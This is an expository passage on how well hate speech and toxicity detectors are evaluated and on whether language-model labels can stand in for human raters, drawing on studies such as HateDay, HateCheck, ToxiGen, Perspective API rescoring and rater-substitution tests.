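Detectors were more likely to miss hateful tweets that were about politics or gender, or that raters had disagreed on. A corpus that leaves out disputed texts would therefore lack some of the hardest cases for detectors.

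Detectors can still help moderators choose what to read first. To catch more than 80% of the hate, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million English tweets a day. Reading the 1% that detectors score highest would catch between 20% and 40% of the hate in most samples.

### Do newer models do better?

Most of HateDay's detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and the two language models were small even then. The 2026 follow-up added GPT-5.1, which received a definition of hate speech and answered yes or no for each tweet. According to Tonneau and colleagues, the model reached high recall only with very low precision. The best of the older detectors had average precisions between 2% and 31%, depending on the language.

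GPT-5.1 may have been somewhat better than this suggests. Its prompt also covered attacks based on age, disability or serious disease, and "subtle or implicit negativity". The raters used a narrower list of groups and looked for direct attacks or incitement to violence, so the model could be marked wrong for flagging an insult to disabled people, even though its prompt told it to. The team also tried only one prompt, and the model's yes/no answers left no threshold to adjust.

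Even so, the task is very demanding when only 0.29% of tweets are hateful. A model with 80% recall has to flag fewer than one in 400 harmless tweets for half of its flags to be correct. Newer models may manage this, but good scores on selected texts can't show that they do. Bazaid and Zubiaga reported an F1 of 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra, but they tested it on comments that a language model had already picked out as likely to be sexist.

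In the follow-up, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best older detector scored highest. A moderator reading only those would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, which is 16 times the rate in a random sample but still far too low for automatic deletion.

### HateCheck's functional tests

An overall score doesn't show which kinds of text a detector gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore built *HateCheck* using functional testing, a software engineering method that checks whether a program gives the required output for specific inputs. They collected 59 candidate tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 people who work on online hate at non-governmental organisations. They kept 29, leaving out those that needed context or had no agreed answer, such as hateful jokes.

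Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". The team generated most of the 3,728 sentences from templates, inserting each of seven groups. Five raters checked each sentence, and agreement between them was 0.93 (Fleiss' kappa).

They tested two versions of the language model BERT, one trained on the Davidson corpus and one on Founta, and two commercial detectors, Perspective API and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests:

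| Example | Hateful? | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | Yes | 89 | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| "I love [group]." | No | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | No | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | No | 29 | 30 | 18 | 79 |
| Swearing without hate | No | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| All 29 tests | | 63 | 60 | 77 | 33 |

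The first three detectors seem to have flagged sentences where a group's name appeared next to a violent or insulting word, regardless of what the sentence meant. They distinguished hateful swearing from harmless swearing, so they weren't relying on swear words alone. SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences mean little, because it also missed 91% of the hateful ones. Labelling every sentence hateful would have been correct 69% of the time, more often than either version of BERT was.

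These results are from 2020 and early 2021, and newer detectors may handle negation much better. But passing the tests wouldn't show that they work well elsewhere because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, a good result only shows the absence of a particular weakness. The test sentences average about nine words and have clear answers by design, whereas real tweets are often ambiguous, depend on earlier messages or attack groups other than the seven in the test. HateCheck also doesn't cover politics, a common target in HateDay. On English texts, Perspective API had an average precision of 95.1% on HateCheck and 10.1% on HateDay.

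For other languages, Tonneau and colleagues used *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages with 27 tests each, except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Scores in different languages aren't quite comparable, since the English version includes both, and Perspective API classified only 28% of the reclaimed slurs correctly.

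### Testing on a different corpus

Testing a detector on a different corpus is stricter than testing it on held-out texts from the same one, because the search terms, raters and definitions change too. Röttger and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which detectors trained on common hate speech corpora did poorly on others. Their own experiment shows that a score on the original corpus can be a poor guide to performance on other texts. They trained one version of BERT on the Davidson corpus and another on Founta, and the two had almost identical macro F1 scores on held-out texts from their own corpora (70.8 and 70.3). On HateCheck, the Davidson version correctly classified 71% of the sentences about disabled people and 35% of those about women, compared with 37% and 52% for the Founta version. Both used the same model, so the difference must come mainly from the training texts and their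 labels.

A website that chooses a detector by its benchmark score could even pick the wrong one. In four of HateDay's eight languages, the best open-source detector beat Perspective API on academic corpora but lost to it on random tweets. The figures are average precision in per cent:

| Language | Academic: open-source | Academic: Perspective API | HateDay: open-source | HateDay: Perspective API |
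|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.8 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Indonesian | 90.2 | 65.5 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Spanish | 54.9 | 50.9 | 11.6 | 34.1 |
| Turkish | 32.1 | 31.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 |

The largest fall was in Indonesian, from 90.2% to 3.5%. The academic sample came from all the available corpora in each language, and developers of open-source detectors usually train on public corpora, so some of these detectors may have been tested on texts they were trained on. Low prevalence reduces every detector's average precision, but it doesn't easily explain why the detectors' ranking changed.

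Training a detector on local data can help if the training data and the benchmark define hate speech in the same way. On HateDay's Nigerian tweets, a detector trained on Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective API. Tonneau and colleagues note that HateDay's guidelines were partly based on that detector's definition of hate speech. In the follow-up study, which used Twitter's definition, Perspective API was the best detector for Nigeria with an average precision of only 5%, so the Nigerian detector can't have scored higher. The tweets were different and few of them were hateful, but the change of definition probably explains much of the fall.

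### Shortcuts through keywords, authors and topics

Detectors can do well on a corpus by learning how its texts were collected. Suppose a team searches for a slur to find 1,000 hateful tweets and adds 1,000 random tweets as harmless examples. A filter that flags the slur would classify nearly all of them correctly. But if, across all of Twitter, a fifth of hateful tweets contain the slur and only a tenth of the tweets that contain it are hateful, the filter's recall there would be 20% and its precision 10%.

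HateCheck revealed this kind of shortcut. The BERT model trained on the Davidson dataset correctly classified as non-hateful all reclaimed uses of the b-word and 89.5% of reclaimed uses of the n-word, but none of the reclaimed uses of two slurs for gay people. It had apparently learned a separate rule for each word rather than learning that a slur's meaning depends on who uses it and how.

Detectors can learn a similar shortcut from who wrote the texts. If a few people wrote most of a corpus's hateful texts, a detector can recognise their favourite phrases or usual subjects. A random split divides each person's posts between the training and test sets, so the shortcut works in the test too. Wulczyn and colleagues' corpus of personal attacks, for instance, has many comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked. Putting all of a person's comments in the same set would prevent a detector from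 scoring well merely by recognising that person. Röttger and colleagues cite research from 2019 and 2020 that found author and topic biases in hate speech corpora.

Topics are harder to separate from labels. If all the comments about immigration in a corpus come from a search for hateful ones, the word "immigrant" predicts the label, and a detector may flag ordinary news about visas. A team can check for this by adding harmless texts on the same topics, or by training on some topics and testing on others. Neither method replaces a random sample, because the team can only balance the topics it has thought of.

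### Change over time and leaked test texts

The slurs, coded phrases and targets in hate speech change over time. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of sentences like HateCheck can't test whether a detector keeps up with these changes. An ordinary random split doesn't test this either, because the training and test texts come from the same months and refer to the same events. HateDay's tweets are several years newer than the Davidson and Founta corpora, which date from 2017 and 2018, so some of the gap between academic and everyday scores could be due to age instead of sampling. HateDay covers a single day before Twitter changed owners in October 2022, and the share of hateful tweets may have changed since.

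Another problem is that developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including public benchmarks, so a model's training data may contain the test texts and their labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites surveys warning that such leaks can make models seem to generalise better than they do. HateCheck's sentences and labels have been online for years, and HateDay is now public too.

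Leaks can also be indirect. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers write new training examples resembling the tests their detector failed. This may well improve the detector, but passing the same tests afterwards is weaker evidence that it handles negation in general. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, warn that this can also happen slowly, as researchers keep the methods that happen to do well on a popular benchmark. They recommend checking for leaks when creating a benchmark and keeping some test items private.

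Another check is to collect new texts, label them with the same schema and see whether scores fall. On a well-known set of school maths problems, models did much worse on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of leaks. For toxic text, a fall could also mean that the language has changed. Testing a small detector on both sets could help distinguish the two explanations, provided its training texts are known and don't include the test. If its score falls as much as the language model's, the new texts are probably just harder, but a leak is more likely if only the language model's score falls.

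### How often do researchers check?

Comparisons like HateDay's are uncommon. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, covering subjects from reasoning to safety:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gives any evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
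| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The first row uses a lenient criterion, since an argument that the tasks resemble real ones was enough to meet it. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls, and their agreement on 46 papers that two of them read had an average kappa of 0.52.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, looked for specific kinds of evidence in 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose ways to measure social concepts in text, such as bias or ideology:

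| Evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Predictive | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Reliability was the most common kind of evidence, probably because teams can calculate it from labels they already have. Predictive evidence requires outside data, and 13 of the 17 papers made no serious attempt to provide it. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that independent second raters would make their coding more reliable. They could also count only the checks that the papers report.

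Neither review is specifically about toxicity corpora, so the shares for those corpora could be higher or lower. One obstacle is the amount of labelling required. HateDay needed 36 raters and 720,000 judgements to find fewer than 2,000 hateful tweets, and those judgements don't show how the tweets affect readers.

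## Can machine-made labels stand in for human ones?

Labelling HateDay at ten seconds per judgement would take 2,000 hours, which few teams can spare. Many researchers therefore use software instead, and for most of the past decade they chose Perspective API.

### What Perspective API's scores mean

Jigsaw launched the service in 2017 and never charged for it. Researchers used it, as did publishers such as the *New York Times*, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It stops working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone toxicity tool and offers no help with moving to a replacement.

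Perspective API gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for each attribute the user requests. The API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Jigsaw described the score as the probability that a reader would see the attribute in the comment. Hartmann and colleagues object that the score matches neither the share of people who would agree nor the severity of the comment. Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, a proportion not found on any real website.

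Adjusting for how common toxic comments are makes a large difference. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in the balanced collection are toxic, a ratio of four toxic comments to one harmless one. On a website where 8% of comments are toxic, harmless comments are 11.5 times as common as toxic ones, so only 4 / (4 + 11.5), or 26%, of the comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic. Researchers often chose a threshold such as 0.7 without reporting why, even though the share of comments above it that are toxic could differ considerably between two websites.

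Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. Scores also varied between languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### One tool as filter, labeller and examiner

To find out how researchers used the service, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases, followed up citations and found 241 papers:

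| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing it as a detector, for comparison with others | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used the scores as their measurement, so any error in the scores carried over into the findings. The counts are approximate because one person classified the papers, mostly from the passages that mention Perspective. A language model also classified them, and its label for the type of use matched the person's 80.3% of the time. The team reread the papers where the labels differed and changed three labels.

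Errors can build up when developers use the same tool at several stages. If a collection has 9,500 harmless comments about gay people and Perspective wrongly flags 1,900 of them, a developer who deletes everything it flags loses a fifth of those harmless comments. A language model trained on the rest may then write about gay people less often or less naturally. If the developer also grades the model with Perspective, the model's outputs will get low toxicity scores, partly because they avoid words that the tool wrongly treats as toxic, and the scores won't show what the filtering removed.

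Machine-made labels can make a test circular when the same tool also grades the results. DExperts, a method for steering a language model away from toxic text, used Perspective's scores both to label the training texts and to grade the results. As with biased human labels, such a test rewards a system for copying the labeller's mistakes, which here are Perspective's. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this circularity is qualitative, so it isn't clear how much it has distorted published results. Developers could check by having people label a sample of the outputs.

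### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective's model without always announcing it. RealToxicityPrompts is a good test of how much this mattered, because Perspective produced all of its labels. The paper took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. It split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, so that language models could be given the prompt to complete.

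Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the dataset in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% decrease, although the counts give 46%. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had been in the top quarter of the scale, the equivalent of about 5,200 remained.

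Perspective may not have become as lenient as these figures suggest. Many of the sentences are in the dataset because an older version gave them high scores, so they probably include many of that version's false alarms. A new version that was just as strict but made different mistakes would also have given many of these sentences lower scores.

Whatever their cause, the changes in scores altered comparisons between language models. HELM, a public ranking of language models, used RealToxicityPrompts to compare 37 of them. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' existing outputs, the share rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd.

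They also rescored texts from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. Its published worst-case score (the highest among 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts) was 33.2%, and the new score for the same texts was 23.6%. A team that compared its own new scores with UDDIA's published score could therefore have reported an improvement of almost ten points that came entirely from the update.

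After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat such a check. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Developers can use this archive to compare a new detector with Perspective on those texts. But it contains no scores for text from future language models, so researchers can't use Perspective scores to rank new models against old ones.

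### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own their measuring tools, and set out ten requirements:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Every result refers to a fixed version of the tool |
| Validity | The documentation states what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | Users can enter the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
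| Uncertainty | The score reflects how far people agree |
| Languages | The maintainers test each language and report it separately |
| Independence | No company controls the tool, and it never grades models trained on its own labels |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the model, the training data and the raters' instructions |
| Legitimacy | Affected communities help define toxicity, and their disagreements stay visible |
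| Accountability | Independent auditors publish the faults, and the maintainers publish the fixes |
| Sustainability | Several institutions pay, so that the tool survives if one of them leaves |

They found no existing detector that meets the first two together. Detoxify has the same definition problems as Jigsaw's corpora. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the model behind its "latest" version can change at any time. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models for moderation, let users write their own definition into the prompt, but the results then depend on wording that few people record carefully.

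Some of the requirements conflict with each other. A tool that considers speakers and targets needs more personal data about them, and publishing raters' backgrounds could expose the raters. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they haven't tested any system against the list or estimated its cost, and that the list may not reflect the views of moderators, affected communities or people outside the West. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published far more about it than competitors did about their own tools, so their criticism doesn't show that Perspective is worse than the others.

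### ToxiGen's labels from prompts

A language model can also write the texts, and the prompts can then supply the labels. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Each prompt contained several hateful or several harmless sentences about a group, and GPT-3 continued with a similar one. The new statement was labelled toxic if the examples were hateful and benign if they were harmless.

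This method produces large numbers of texts that are hard to find online. When checked against a word list, 98.2% of the statements contain no swearing or slurs. For each group, there are about as many benign statements as toxic ones, so a detector can't succeed by treating the group's name as a sign of toxicity.

For about 14,000 statements, the team used a procedure called ALICE to make the texts harder to classify. As GPT-3 generated each sentence, ALICE gave equal weight to GPT-3's probability for each possible next word and the probability that an existing detector, HateBERT, would misclassify the sentence so far. After hateful examples, ALICE therefore favoured words that made HateBERT more likely to classify the sentence as harmless.

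To compare the two methods, the team generated one statement with each from the same 125 prompts. Raters then judged how harmful the statements were. Their judgement matched the label from the prompt in these shares of cases:

| Label from the prompt | Ordinary generation | With ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |

The benign labels are quite reliable, but the toxic ones are much less so. If the rate for ordinary generation held for the whole dataset, about 44,000 of the 137,000 statements labelled toxic would not seem toxic to raters. ALICE did worse because words that lead a detector to classify a sentence as harmless often do make it harmless. According to the abstract, people labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech, but this figure seems to cover only statements that raters had already found toxic, so it doesn't support the labels from the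 prompts.

Labels with this many errors can still be useful for training. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained HateBERT on ToxiGen and tested it on two datasets of human-written text. Its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on Social Bias Frames and from 0.47 to 0.66 on Dynamically Generated Hate Speech. The same labels would make an unfair test, because a detector that agreed perfectly with the raters would appear to miss a third of the toxic statements. For testing, the team provides a separate set of 792 statements, each rated by three people. All three agreed on 55% of the statements, and alpha was 0.64.

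### Nine language models on the hate speech scale

Newer language models can answer the same questions as human raters, so researchers can compare their answers directly. Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine models from 2024 to 2026 the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The models rated 5,990 comments for which most human raters had agreed on the target group, and 70 example comments with more than 200 human raters each.

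They first built a scale from the models' answers alone, using the same kind of Rasch model that the corpus's creators had used. This scale ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. A researcher who only wants to know which of two comments is more hateful could probably use either scale.

A rank correlation doesn't show where people and models draw the line, however. Sachdeva and Boudol therefore placed the nine models on the human scale and estimated each one's severity, where a lower value means that a rater applies hateful labels more readily. All nine were below the median person. The last column shows what this would mean for a yes/no question on which a rater with a severity of 0 had a 50% chance of saying yes:

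| Model | Severity | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (r = 0.52), so newer models may be closer to people in how readily they flag.

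The difference also varied by question, so a researcher could not correct for it with one uniform adjustment. All nine models had an especially low threshold for answering "yes" to the question about hate speech, while most had a high threshold for saying that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. When a comment told an immigrant to learn the language, 65% of people labelled it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions literally but label almost any negative remark near a group's name as hate speech. Some of the older detectors in HateCheck made a similar mistake.

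Most models also flagged less when the questions started with genocide and ended with sentiment. The effect was statistically clear for Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, the four least capable of the nine. It was largest for GPT-OSS, where this order would lower a 50% chance of a more hateful answer to 35%.

The models also treated target groups differently. Compared with the human scale, all nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models also generally flagged comments about Black people less readily, while the less capable ones generally flagged them more readily. Because these comparisons take the human scores as the standard, we can't tell from them whether the models exaggerated hatred of Muslims or the human raters overlooked some of it.

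None of this would be obvious from the models' agreement with each other, which was higher than people's on nine of the ten questions. These are some of the results for the 70 example comments:

| Question | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Average kappa between a model and the median human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
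| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

On the hate speech question, the models agreed with each other far more than people did, but their answers matched people's least. A majority vote across several models would do little to correct an error they share. The study covered one mostly English corpus and used one answer from each model per comment. Some models' training data may also have included the corpus's public labels.

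### Label collapse in Bengali comments

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, found the opposite tendency. They had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the same comments. The table shows how often each rater chose certain labels:

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
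|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Sentiment "neutral" | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Topic "other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |

On average, the models missed about 80% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. Pramanik and colleagues call this label collapse, because the models defaulted to a few safe labels. It also made the models' agreement misleading. On a larger sample, all four nearly always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.001, about the level expected by chance.

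The instructions are an obvious possible cause. Raters were supposed to choose "other", "neutral" and "no" whenever a comment was unclear, and the models' prompt also included an instruction to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions rather than the individual models, but they didn't test a version without the default answers. Claude had the same instructions and used "neutral" and "other" much less often than people did, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. The models also received the comments in a spreadsheet, and they might have done better with one comment at a time.

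Detectors trained on these labels had the same problem. When tested for sarcasm against the human labels, BanglaBERT, a Bengali language model, had an accuracy of 0.94 and a macro F1 of 0.48. A program that never labelled any text sarcastic would have scored 0.93 and 0.48.

Together with Sachdeva and Boudol's results, this makes it hard to predict whether a model will flag too much or too little. The language, the prompt and the answer options can all change the result, so a team can't rely on a correction from someone else's study.

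### Do model labels favour some groups' views?

People disagree about toxicity, so a model could match the average rater well and still agree with one group more than another. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, looked for this in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each label the texts using three prompts, for about 75,000 labels in total, and compared every label with those of individual human raters.

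The differences were small, with the estimated probability of a model agreeing with one group over another staying between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means neither group is favoured. The favoured group also changed between datasets. The models agreed more often with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, and more often with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the human raters predicted a model's agreement with them far better than the raters' demographics did.

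Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. That seems too strong, because they compared only men with everyone else, white people with everyone else, and people with and without a college education. If a model's labels matched Asian raters' labels more closely and Black raters' less closely, the two effects could cancel out within the "non-white" group, as opposite differences largely did in Goyal and colleagues' study. The three language models in their study are also dated.

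The results don't conflict with Sachdeva and Boudol's, since the two studies measured different things. A model can agree equally often with Muslim and non-Muslim raters and still flag comments about Muslims more readily than comments about gay people.

### The case for machine labels

Even so, Pozzobon and colleagues warn that reading highly toxic material can do lasting psychological harm, and Brown and colleagues argue that the benefit of sparing people this work may sometimes outweigh the harm from less representative labels. Machine labels are also cheap enough to cover every text in a large collection, which makes it possible to study rare kinds of abuse.

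Machine labels are also more consistent than human ones, because a model doesn't get tired or bored and a team can run the same version with the same prompt years later. To do this, the team needs a model it can download and keep, since a commercial service may change or close, as Perspective did.

Teams can combine human and machine labels. A model could sort a large collection first, and people could label the uncertain texts plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because people who see only what the model flagged can't find what it missed. The people labelling should also work without seeing the model's answers, unlike the experts who reviewed GPT-4's labels for BEADs.

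### When is substitution justified?

Perfect agreement with people is an unreasonable standard, since people don't agree perfectly with each other. A fairer question is whether the model is about as good as one more human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this into a statistical test for texts that all have the same raters:

1. Leave out one rater. For each text, check whether the model's answer or that person's answer fits the remaining raters' answers better. A tie counts as a win for both.
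2. Calculate the share of texts on which each of them wins, and subtract the model's share from the person's.
3. Test whether the difference is smaller than a margin, ε. The margin allows the model to be slightly worse, because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The model can replace human raters if it passes against at least half of them.

Suppose the person wins or ties on 88 of 100 comments and the model on 84, and the team has set ε at 0.1. The difference of 0.04 is below the margin, but with so few comments, a gap this small could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13), so the model doesn't pass against this rater. With the same shares on 400 comments, p would be about 0.01 and the model would pass.

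In most toxicity corpora, different people rate different texts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea of replacing a human rater with a model to such corpora. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and several human answers for each, then swaps one of these answers for the model's. The model passes if the mixed panel agrees about as well as the all-human panel. In trials with 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

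Rare labels need special care in both tests. For example, three raters might agree on all of 1,000 comments, ten of which are threats, while a model never answers "threat". Under the first test, the model loses to each rater on only ten comments, a difference of 0.01. With a margin of 0.1, it passes easily even though it never detects a threat. A test based on a panel's agreement can catch the problem if it uses a coefficient that corrects for chance. Replacing one of the three raters with this model would lower Krippendorff's alpha from 1 to about 0.5. A team should therefore test each dimension separately and include enough texts that have the label.

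A pass applies only to the model version, prompt and kind of text tested. It also depends on the human raters. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, raters called tweets in African-American English offensive less often when told to consider the author's likely race. A model that passed a test against raters without those instructions could fail one against raters who had them.
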